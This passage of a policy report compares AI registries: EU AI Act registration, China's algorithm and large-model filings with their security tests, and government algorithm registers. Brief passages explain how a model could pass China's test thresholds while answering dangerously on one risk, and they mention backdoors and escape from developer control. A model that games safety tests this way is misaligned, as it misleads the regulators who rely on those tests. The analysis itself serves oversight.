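Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 also postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

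The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the act's chapter on high-risk AI, but the duty to register is in Article 49, which is in Section 5. On a literal reading, that duty has therefore applied since August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* lists it as formally applicable from that date, and Henning noted that companies might have to register by then.

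There are good arguments against the literal reading. Article 49 applies to high-risk systems and to those exempt under Article 6(3), but lawmakers postponed the section containing Article 6, which defines both groups. Until Article 6 applies, arguably no system belongs to either group. A provider registering a high-risk system now would also have to declare compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. The act's fines for failing to register a high-risk system depend on Article 16, which lawmakers also postponed.

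The Commission appears to take this view. Its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list registration among the rules that started in August 2026, and its general FAQ gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for the obligations on Annex III systems. A court could disagree, but it would be hard to punish a company for not registering in a database that had not opened. Registration will most likely begin in practice with the other high-risk rules. Lawmakers could have removed the doubt by adding Article 49 to the list of postponed provisions.

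Many existing products may never enter the database. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. According to the recitals, one lawful sale before the rules begin is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. A company could sell its first licence for a hiring tool in November 2027 and go on selling the tool unregistered for years.

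Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* reports that Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that this creates an incentive to launch the riskiest systems early. Software companies revise their products constantly, so the protection may not last long for most of them. How long it lasts will depend largely on which updates the authorities treat as significant.

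### The state of the database

The European Commission has put a trial version of the site online. It is labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept", and the welcome page shows no entries. In *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, the Commission calls it the official database and promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU".

The finished database will show which listed products are on sale and which public bodies use them. It will leave out systems used by the police, border agencies and the power grid, as well as any older systems the rules don't cover. It will contain almost no information about use by private companies, where most people will encounter hiring or credit systems.

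### Example: a hiring tool

Suppose it is 2028, the database is open, and a fictional Dutch company called Kestrel launches a hiring tool, Sift. The tool puts job applications into a standard layout and flags those that lack a qualification the employer has marked as essential. A recruiter makes the decisions.

Annex III covers software that filters job applications, including Sift. Kestrel claims the exemption on the grounds that Sift only performs a preparatory task. This is convincing for the rearranging but less so for the flags, because a recruiter with 900 applications may never open the flagged ones, and Sift would then in effect have rejected those people. If Sift also scored applicants on their likely job performance, it would be profiling them, and Kestrel could not claim the exemption.

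Kestrel keeps its assessment in its own records and registers Sift. The public entry lists Kestrel's contact details, Sift's name, purpose and status, and the condition Kestrel relies on.

A woman in Porto whose application was rejected looks up Sift. She learns that Kestrel considers it preparatory, but not why, even though recruiters may treat its flag as a rejection. She cannot tell from the entry whether Kestrel sells Sift in Portugal or whether the employer that rejected her uses it. Even if the employer were the city council, it would not have to register its use of Sift, because public authorities have to register only their use of high-risk systems. Because Kestrel claims that Sift is preparatory, the database omits its customers as well as most of the information about the product.

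The Portuguese regulator is better placed because it can demand Kestrel's assessment, but it has to choose which companies to ask. Under the original annex, it could have listed every exempt hiring tool sold in Portugal, read a short justification for each and started with the tools that had the weakest justifications. Now it has to write to the providers first, or wait for a complaint from someone who has no more information than the woman in Porto.

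If the regulator concludes that Sift is high-risk, it can order Kestrel to meet the full requirements, and it can fine the company if Kestrel misclassified the tool to avoid them. Kestrel would then have to file the longer entry, and the council would have to register its use. This would have been unlikely under the Commission's original proposal, because the regulator might never have heard of Sift. The compromise kept the most important information on record, which is that the product exists and its provider has claimed an exemption.

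### Which AI agents would have to register?

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as decisions. Agents easily fit this definition. Whether a provider has to register an agent depends on the use the provider intends for it, not on how much the agent does without human approval.

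| Agent | Where the provider registers it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screens job applicants and rejects some of them | Public database | Listed employment use, and evaluating people is profiling, so no exemption |
| Decides benefit claims for a city | Public database, where the city also registers its use | Listed public service with a public deployer |
| Assesses the reliability of evidence for the police | Secure section | Law enforcement |
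| Acts as a safety component in an electricity grid | National register | Critical infrastructure |
| Orders chairs for a dental practice | Nowhere | Buying goods is not a listed use |
| Writes and runs code on a company's servers | Nowhere | Not a listed use, however much damage a mistake could do |

An agent in one of the listed areas will rarely qualify for the exemption, because the conditions describe tools that help a person reach a decision, and an agent usually acts on its own. A provider might try to get round this by dividing a hiring agent into several agents, each with a narrow task, and claiming the exemption for each. The regulator would then have to decide whether these were several systems or one.

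General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Suppose a company sells an agent for all kinds of office work and forbids customers to use it to choose between job applicants. The company does not intend a listed use, so it has nothing to register. If an employer uses the agent to shortlist candidates anyway, Article 25 can make the employer the provider, because the employer has given the agent a new, high-risk purpose. The employer would then have to register the agent and show that it meets the act's requirements.

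Few employers will realise this, and those that do may be unable to comply. When someone turns a company's system into a high-risk one, the company must normally help that new provider and hand over technical documents. Under the 2026 amendments, it has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not make this change. A company can therefore keep its general-purpose agent out of the database by adding a sentence to its terms of sale, and a customer that makes the agent high-risk anyway can be left without the documents it needs to register it.

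The amendments do strengthen supervision of some agents. When the same company develops both an agent and its underlying general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office now supervises the agent in most cases. The office can fine the company for breaking any applicable provision of the act, including by failing to register an exempt system.

Even a registered agent would be difficult to trace. The database lists products, so a single entry covers every running copy, and it does not list private companies that use the agent. A landlord who receives an offer from an agent could at best learn who made the software, but not who the agent was acting for.

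The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it, but only within the eight existing areas. It could add another kind of hiring or credit agent, for example. The EU would have to amend the act itself to cover agents that shop, negotiate or write code for ordinary businesses.

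## How do China and other countries register AI services?

China has the largest working registry of private AI services. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began registering recommendation algorithms in 2022 and chatbots and other generative AI in 2023. Unlike the European and American schemes, the Chinese registry covers almost any AI service offered to the public, and officials test chatbots before companies can launch them.

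### The algorithm filing of 2022

China's rules for recommendation algorithms, which decide things like which posts a user sees first or which courier gets an order, took effect on March 1, 2022. Article 24 requires a company to file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The rules don't define either term, but the test is roughly whether a service could influence what many people believe or get them to act together. A news feed clearly could, unlike a program that predicts how much stock a warehouse will need. Pi and colleagues found that in practice the duty applies to all public-facing AI services, including image generators and models that outside programmers can use, wherever the developer is based.

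The 2022 rules gave companies ten working days after launch to file, so their drafters seem to have wanted a record of services already running. A company that didn't file could get a warning or an order to correct the violation. If it refused to comply, or the case was serious, the fine was 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) unless another law set a different penalty, according to Digital Policy Alert.

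The regulator published the first thirty filings in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, found almost nothing useful in the filings. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media site, gave the easily guessed explanation that the algorithm adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

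Sheehan and Du then read the manual for companies using the filing website. Its screenshots showed that the regulator collected much more than it published. Companies had to name every training data set and its source, state whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. They did not have to hand over the code or give officials direct access to the algorithm.

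Officials may not have understood everything they received. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance's staff had to explain their algorithms with metaphors and simplified language. But Sheehan and Du also thought the registry would help officials find out what they didn't know and give them a base for further requirements, which the regulator soon imposed on generative AI.

### The filing for generative AI

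Rules on AI-generated images, video and voices extended the filing duty in January 2023. That August, China brought in broader rules for all generative AI, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces in English. Article 17 requires any company that meets the earlier public-opinion test to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 procedure.

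Although the written rules had changed little, in practice the regulator created a second, much harder procedure, which Chinese lawyers call the large-model filing. The pseudonymous Bit Wise interviewed lawyers who had guided companies through it between April and June 2024, and described the process in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. A company would usually begin with the ordinary algorithm filing, which was largely a formality. If its product was for the public, officials would then ask for the large-model filing. One of the lawyers said that the practice had come first and formal law-making might follow.

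The 2023 rules exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a very powerful model and use it only in-house without filing it. The American proposals for a model registry have the same gap. Offering access through a programming interface counts as a service. People in the industry say officials have sometimes asked for filings even for products meant only for business customers.

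Foreign services have to meet the same requirements. If a service does not comply, Article 20 requires the regulator to have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking it. This gives China more leverage over foreign developers than a fine would. Apple has filed its Apple Intelligence service, and in November 2026 the filing was extended to tablets and laptops, according to a headline published with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

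### What companies submit

Every filing names a person responsible for the algorithm and includes that person's identity document and proof of employment, along with the company's business licence. The company describes its data sources, the model's design and what the company does to reduce risks. It also explains where users encounter the algorithm in the product, how many people use the product each month and how the company protects children.

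The regulator has written seven templates for the security self-assessment, one for each type of algorithm. The template for algorithms that assign work to couriers covers how the company evaluates the algorithms' decisions. The templates for generative AI cover the security of the model and its data, which the templates for search and recommendation do not. McKernon and colleagues' American proposal would use one set of fields for every model. Separate templates take more work to maintain, but they let officials ask a delivery company about its couriers without asking a chatbot maker the same question.

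A large-model filing also includes the service agreement that users accept and the rules for annotators, the workers who label training data or rate a model's answers. These documents, the blocked keywords and the test questions stay with the regulator. During an inspection, officials can require the company to explain where its training data came from, and they must keep confidential any trade secrets they learn.

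China's experience is relevant to the dispute over whether a registry of frontier models should record the sources of training data. Chinese companies have disclosed their sources confidentially since 2022 and kept launching products. But they had little choice, and an American company worried about copyright lawsuits could fight the same requirement in court.

### The security tests

A national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025 sets out what the self-assessment for generative AI should contain. Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark that companies have to meet in practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

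The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine cover discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, sex, age or health. Another twelve cover commercial violations, such as infringing copyright, and harm to other people's health, reputation or privacy. The last two, inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice.

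A company writes banks of test questions about these risks and updates them at least once a month. The assessment then draws random samples.

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, judged by people | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| The same, judged by keywords or software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
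| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The main bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, its history and its heroes and martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics. The chatbot has to give answers that officials find acceptable.

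A pass mark of 90% allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000, even if they all concern the same risk. Suppose a company includes only the minimum of 50 questions on terrorism in a bank of 2,000. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 50 and good answers to the rest would score about 97.5%. It could also pass the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions in that test's bank were about terrorism and the model answered only those, it would still refuse 96%. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but it would need larger samples.

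Chance also affects the result. A model that would refuse only 93% of the forbidden questions over a very long test has roughly a one-in-ten chance of reaching 95% on a sample of 300.

The standard also regulates training data. Before collecting data from a source such as a website, the company checks a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks the data again after collection. The company also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and monitoring, which it updates every week.

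Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. In its introduction to the standard, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how often they release new models.

### How a filing became an approval

Bit Wise points out that two experts on Chinese AI policy have described the filing in almost opposite ways. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies did not need a licence and only had to register their security assessments with a local office of the regulator. Matt Sheehan, co-author of the Carnegie study, wrote that officials treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

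Bit Wise's interviews suggest that each was right about a different procedure. The algorithm filing works much as Zhang described. For the large-model filing, companies create test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. If officials find its answers unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and resubmits it, sometimes repeatedly. Some lawyers said the regulator had passed the testing to outside agencies, but they didn't know which ones.

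One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail the process, since it can always change the model and try again. This amounts to licensing without formal refusals, so a company that spends a year revising and resubmitting its application has no decision to appeal against. Pi and colleagues also found no explicit legal basis for the in-person part of the procedure. Critics of the American proposals fear that registration would turn into licensing there too.

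The regulator publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside it knows how many models the tests have delayed or stopped. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr counted 305 models in the country and found that about 45% had completed the filing. But Bit Wise notes that 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have intended to offer them to the public.

City officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time there to two months by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The shorter wait might mean that companies now prepare better or that officials check less, and the average alone doesn't show which.

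Companies have strong reasons to file besides the penalties. Some app stores ask for an algorithm registration number before they list an app, much as medical journals ask for a trial's registration number. Local governments also offer rewards. Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, ten times the largest fine in the 2022 rules. This subsidy may also encourage companies to register algorithms that hardly anyone uses.

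### The lighter route for apps

Many companies build products on someone else's model. If an app directly calls a model that has already completed the filing, the company registers the app with the regulator's local office instead of going through the full national procedure.

Lantern, a fictional company in Hangzhou, wants to offer a travel assistant. If it trains its own model and opens the assistant to the public, it needs the large-model filing. If the assistant sends each question to an Alibaba model that has already been filed, Lantern registers locally. If only Lantern's staff use the assistant, the 2023 rules don't apply.

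Once the app is running, Lantern must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number in the app or on its product page. Users can then find out whose model the app uses. Officials who discover a fault in that model could also search for the apps that depend on it, which the EU database will not let them do.

The lighter route relies on an app behaving much as its underlying model did in testing. That's a reasonable assumption for an assistant that only suggests hotels, but less so if Lantern gives the model new instructions and connects it to a payment service. The tests covered the model's answers, not what it might do with someone's money.

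### What the filings reveal

By October 31, 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps or features through the lighter route, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated November 20.

By the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 services and registered 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). They filed another 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 they filed in all of 2025. The number of registered apps more than doubled over the same ten months. Companies registered 224 apps in September and October, while Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 133 for July and August.

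Officials completed 133 full filings in September and October, or about two a day. In 2024, when filings totaled 190, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving the thorough procedure for riskier models. The regulator has not published how many people review the filings, so it's hard to know how closely they examine each one.

The older algorithm filing system has a longer list. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. A company that files a large model has usually filed its algorithm first, so adding the two lists' totals would count some products twice.

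About 87% of the algorithm entries were for generative AI, either as a service to users or as technology supplied to other companies. About 76% of the organisations had registered only one algorithm, while Tencent had 33 entries, ByteDance 23 and Baidu 19. DeepSeek had only two, the first of which appeared in the June 2024 list, seven months before its model became famous around the world in January 2025. A reader of that list could have learned that DeepSeek was preparing a product, but not how good it would be.

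The lists are much less informative about services that should have filed but did not. In July 2026 the regulator announced that the first stage of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over six times the number of filed services and registered apps combined. Some of those products may have broken other rules, such as the duty to label AI-generated content, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how many companies avoid filing. The figure does suggest that the regulator looks for offenders outside its own list, which the American drone registry could not do.

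### Companion chatbots and agents

China continued to expand the system on April 10, 2026, when the regulator and four other departments issued rules for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. Providers must keep these services secure from deployment to shutdown and may not share records of users' conversations with third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The rules took effect in July, and one such service was among the filings completed in September and October.

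Those filings also included three services that run on a phone, after seven in July and August. A model on a phone is harder to supervise because it can work offline, so the national standard puts the supervision on the phone as well. The user activates the service through an official channel, and software on the phone checks the model's output against a keyword list and keeps a log. When the phone is online, it fetches new keywords and security updates.

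None of these rules creates an entry for an AI agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviewed the Chinese system in October and concluded that the system reaches agents "not at all" and reaches their actions only by making the provider liable for the service. A company offering the public a shopping agent would probably still have to file it as a generative AI service. But, as with the EU database, a shop that received an order from the agent could not use the filing to identify the customer.

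A general AI law might change this. It has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023, and in July 2026 China's economic planning agency called for faster work on it. For now, government interest in agents seems to be at least partly about promoting them. In July 2026, for example, the city of Wuhan consulted the public on measures to support companies that develop agents.

### Safety oversight or content control?

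The rules give good reason to see the registry as a tool of censorship. The first article of the 2022 rules, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), lists promoting socialist values as an aim, ahead of national security and citizens' rights. The 2023 rules put the same values first in their list of what a service must respect. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that officials testing a model were mainly concerned with the content of its answers. Sheehan and Du argued that the registry reinforces the Communist Party's role as the final judge of what counts as a risk.

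Yet much of the system would be familiar to consumer protection agencies elsewhere. According to the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the 2022 rules ban companies from using customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices and require them to let users switch off personalised recommendations. The standard for generative AI requires developers to check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and to let users keep their conversations out of training. It suggests that this setting be no more than four clicks away.

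The standard's 31 risks mostly leave out the dangers that worry the designers of frontier registries. None of them covers a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or escape its developer's control. A tester might count instructions for making a weapon under "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard measures whether a model's answers are acceptable, not what the model can do. A model with dangerous abilities could therefore pass if its answers during the test were polite and legal.

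The Chinese registry is mainly a means of controlling content, though it also provides substantial consumer protection. Officials already see models before the public does and can delay a launch, two powers that New York's registrar lacks. Pi and colleagues compare the registry to scaffolding because the regulator has repeatedly added duties to it without building a new system. Tests for dangerous abilities could be the next addition, but they would require specialists, and the exemption for in-house models would still leave out some of the systems most worth testing.

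Another government could copy the procedure without the political questions, for example by giving officials test accounts and having app stores check for a registration number. Copying the regulator's freedom to withhold a number indefinitely and without publishing its reasons would be unwise, because it would let officials censor a model regardless of what the written list of risks contains.

### Registers outside China

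Many countries have algorithm registers, but these often leave out private companies' systems, such as chatbots for the public. Pi and colleagues mention registers in Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada. They found none in Europe that covered private-sector systems. Canada's register, announced in November 2025, lists AI used by the federal government.

When the EU database opens, it will cover some private products, but mostly not the ones in China's registry. A general chatbot has to be filed in China but usually doesn't have to be registered in the EU database. A tool that ranks job applicants for employers would generally have to be registered in the EU, but it might not need a large-model filing in China because the public doesn't use it. Chinese officials have interpreted "public" broadly, however. European lawmakers initially focused on decisions that can harm an individual,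 while Chinese regulators were concerned with what a large audience might read or hear.

China's three procedures compare as follows.

| Procedure | Who uses it | What officials do | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing, since 2022 | Providers of public services that recommend, search, rank, filter, assign work or generate content | Check the documents online | Basic details and a filing number |
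| Large-model filing, since 2023 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Review the documents and test the model before launch | Basic details and a filing number; no test results |
| Local registration | Makers of apps that directly call a filed model | Record the app without the full review | The model's name and number, displayed with the app |

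## What do governments' lists of their own AI systems show?

Some governments have published lists of their own algorithms since 2020, before any began registering private companies' AI. Auditors and researchers have checked several of these lists, so there is some evidence on how complete they are and what readers can do with them.

### Amsterdam and Helsinki

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers in September 2020. Each was a website where the city described some of its algorithms and why it used them. Entries were voluntary. *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) counted eight in total. Helsinki's five were mainly about chatbots. Amsterdam's three covered systems that checked parked cars, sorted complaints about public spaces, and estimated how likely it was that someone was illegally letting a home to tourists.

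The philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the registers within a month of their launch, arguing that officials would act more carefully if they might be watched. Cath and Jansen replied that the public could not scrutinize what the cities left out. Neither register covered welfare or policing, where algorithms had already done serious harm. Amsterdam's parking entry described the city's own scanning vehicles but not the commercial ones there. Its entry on crowd monitoring did not mention that the police had tested facial recognition in the same places. Cath and Jansen called such limited openness "ethics theater". They also objected that registering a system after the city has adopted it skips the question of whether the city should use it at all.

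During 2021 Amsterdam removed two entries from the register's front page, including one for a camera system that checked whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic. Cath and Jansen could not tell why the city removed them. People often complain about a tool only after it has affected them, so a register should keep entries for tools that are no longer in use and make them easy to find.

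Cath and Jansen's prediction that cities would probably never register their most sensitive uses now looks too pessimistic. They were judging registers less than a year old. The national register that followed has entries from the Dutch tax authority and from an inspectorate that uses an algorithm to decide which care providers to examine first.

### Four national registers

The Dutch national register opened in December 2022 with 109 entries, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024). The government created it after a childcare benefits scandal in which officials relying partly on algorithms wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). By June 5, 2026, 513 public bodies had joined and the register had 1,450 entries, according to the Algorithm Register's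 *Dashboard* (2026). Only 41 entries were for high-risk AI systems, 653 were for "impactful" algorithms, and just over half were for other algorithms. Amsterdam had published 69 entries. Maastricht and Zwolle had joined without publishing any, and Gouda had not joined.

No Dutch statute requires public bodies to use the register, although EU law will require them to enter their use of high-risk systems in the European database. Ministries promised parliament that they would register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. In September 2025 the responsible junior minister decided not to make registration a legal duty for now, according to the interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In exceptional cases, bodies can withhold information, such as details that would harm a criminal investigation, and keep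 an internal record instead, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

The British list uses a common template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Public bodies could fill it in voluntarily from 2022, and in February 2024 the government announced that central departments would have to. By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Public bodies had therefore published about six records in the first two years or more, when publication was mostly voluntary. The total later reached 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* has since counted 136 records from 73 bodies.

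A British record describes a tool's data and technology, how the public body manages risks and what trained staff do with the output, according to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows bodies to withhold details that could endanger people, hinder law enforcement, damage someone's commercial interests or help people cheat the system.

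American federal agencies list their "use cases", meaning particular applications of AI. An executive order that President Trump signed in 2020 first required these lists, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* explains, and a statute now requires them too. Agencies must publish their lists at least once a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory*. The government-wide inventory for 2025, published in April 2026, has 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, which had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them.

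That total is a poor measure of how quickly the government is adopting AI. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that it rose 105% in a year, from 1,757. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives the 2024 figure as about 2,133, which would make the rise 69%. NASA alone went from about 18 use cases to 425. A Brookings researcher told FedScoop that the overall growth probably came from better reporting, new uses and NASA's increase.

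The counting rules also changed. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies certify their use of common commercial tools as a group instead of listing each one. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from this certification. Other agencies must still list every high-impact use separately, even if it relies on a commercial product.

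Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 institutions. Officials assembled it from documents they already had, including answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. An entry gives the system's name, developer, purpose, main users, status, capabilities, data sources and expected results. The register leaves out low-risk AI built into common commercial tools, such as spell checkers and virtual assistants, according to BABL AI's *Canada Launches First-Ever Public Register Tracking AI Use Across Federal Government*. This exclusion is sensible for spell checkers, but virtual assistants may not stay low-risk if they can act on their own.

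### How much is missing?

The number of entries in a register is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many there should be. The Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) produced one in *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) by asking 70 central government bodies to list the AI systems they were using or had tested in the past five years. All of them replied, reporting 433 systems in total. Only 22 of these (5%) were in the national register.

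The 5% figure overstates the failure to register systems. Of the 433 systems, 167 were experiments still under way and 141 had ended, and the rules did not require bodies to register every system. Bodies were using 120. But even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the share would be only 18%. The auditors also did not check the replies and excluded military and national security systems, so the true number of systems was probably higher. *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), by the campaign group Open State Foundation, put the share registered after two years at 2%.

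The audit also found that government bodies had rated 30 of the 433 systems as high-risk and had not assessed the risks of more than half. They had an incentive to choose lower ratings, which would spare them the EU AI Act's strict duties. The small number of high-risk entries in the Dutch register may therefore reflect this incentive as much as the systems' actual risks.

Progress since the audit has been uneven. In June 2025 the tax authority had 84 impactful algorithms to deal with and had published 35 entries, according to another letter to the Tweede Kamer. The benefits office, which was at the centre of the childcare scandal, planned to publish its entries only in 2026. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) still rated progress on registration as insufficient in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). It blamed the near absence of any duty to register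 and urged the new government to introduce one quickly for public bodies.

The American experience suggests that a duty would help less than the Dutch authority hopes. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a paper on AI in government grants, reports that Lawrence, Cui and Ho reviewed an early version of the federal inventory and found that nearly half of agencies had left out known uses of machine learning. They suggested that officials lacked training and resources. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review of 45 federal AI requirements that could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of them from public records. Agencies might have met some of the others without publishing proof.

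The inventory has grown a great deal since Lawrence, Cui and Ho examined it, so their figure shouldn't be applied to today's version. But FedScoop reports that agencies still vary widely in how many high-impact uses they disclose.

The British government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool its departments had identified by March 2025 as covered by the rules, and it says it did. The promise did not cover tools that departments had failed to identify, or tools belonging to the public bodies attached to those departments. Canada's register has entries from 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Some of the others may not use AI, but readers cannot tell them from those that use it and have not reported it.

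### Harmful systems that were missing

Campaigners exposed SyRI, one of the best-known harmful systems in the Netherlands, without help from a register. The government used it to look for possible welfare fraud. Rights organisations, a trade union and two writers sued the state over it and won. The judge found that it violated international human rights standards and Dutch law. The government had disclosed little about how SyRI worked, which became a central issue in the case.

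SyRI predated Amsterdam's register, so the city cannot be blamed for omitting it. Cath and Jansen argue that, given the government's secrecy, officials probably would not have registered the system anyway. An entry in Amsterdam's register also would not have helped people in the other cities where the authorities tried SyRI.

A more recent example comes from Canada, where the immigration department uses a tool called Chinook to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. Lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about Chinook, but Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined all 409 entries in the federal register and could not find it by name. They could not tell whether officials had left it out or described it under another name. Someone whose visa was refused would have the same difficulty, so a register should include the names that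 staff and the public use.

A register limited to AI may also omit a simple rule-based program that decides who gets a benefit, because the program doesn't meet the definition of AI. The Dutch register covers algorithms of all kinds, including those that follow rules written by people.

### Two entries compared

One of the riskier systems in the Canadian register is Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag travellers and goods. The Dutch Algorithm Register lists NiZo, which helps the health inspectorate choose which new care providers to examine first. The table compares Das and colleagues' account of the Canadian entry with the summary of NiZo in the Dutch register's search results.

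| Question | Fuzzy Search, Canada | NiZo, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Flagging high-risk travellers and goods | Deciding which new care providers to examine first |
| How does it work? | Indexes, scores and ranks records from several data sets | Follows fixed rules in a decision tree |
| What information does it use? | 28 banks of personal data, the most of any system in the register | A form that each new provider fills in |
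| What is its risk category? | No such field among those Das and colleagues list | "Impactful" algorithm |
| Has anyone assessed its impact? | No such field among those they list | Yes, for data protection |
| What do staff do with the result? | Almost no information | The inspectorate may request something further from the provider |
| How often is it wrong? | No such field among those they list | Not in the summary |

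Suppose the Canadian border agency keeps stopping a woman whose name resembles a smuggler's. She can learn from the register entry that Fuzzy Search exists and ranks possible matches, but not how often the top match is the wrong person or whether an officer has to stop everyone the system flags. Das and colleagues could not work out whether officers treat a flag as advice or as an instruction. This matters for safety because an officer who can ignore a bad match may catch the system's mistakes.

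The Dutch summary is more informative about oversight. It shows care providers that the inspectorate has assessed the effects on personal data, that NiZo is in use and that the entry last changed in April 2026. But a data protection assessment examines how an organisation handles personal information, and would not normally test whether the rules pick out dangerous providers. If the rules put a dangerous clinic near the bottom of the list, patients could be hurt before an inspector looked at it.

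The inspectorate has a good reason to withhold the exact rules, because a bad clinic could use them to choose answers that keep it off the inspectors' list. It could still publish an error rate, showing how many of the providers it later found unsafe had received a low priority, without revealing how the algorithm ranked them.

Other entries have similar gaps. Almost a quarter of the Canadian ones don't specify what data the system uses, and many describe error-prone tasks without mentioning that the system could make mistakes. In the United States, Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found some of the Justice Department's entries ambiguous. He said it was extremely difficult to tell how good the tools were or who was auditing them, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

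A link to a full impact assessment would fill some of these gaps. Canada already requires federal bodies to assess the automated systems they use to make decisions and to publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a study that found published assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, though the requirement may not apply to all of them.

### Has anyone used an entry to correct a harm?

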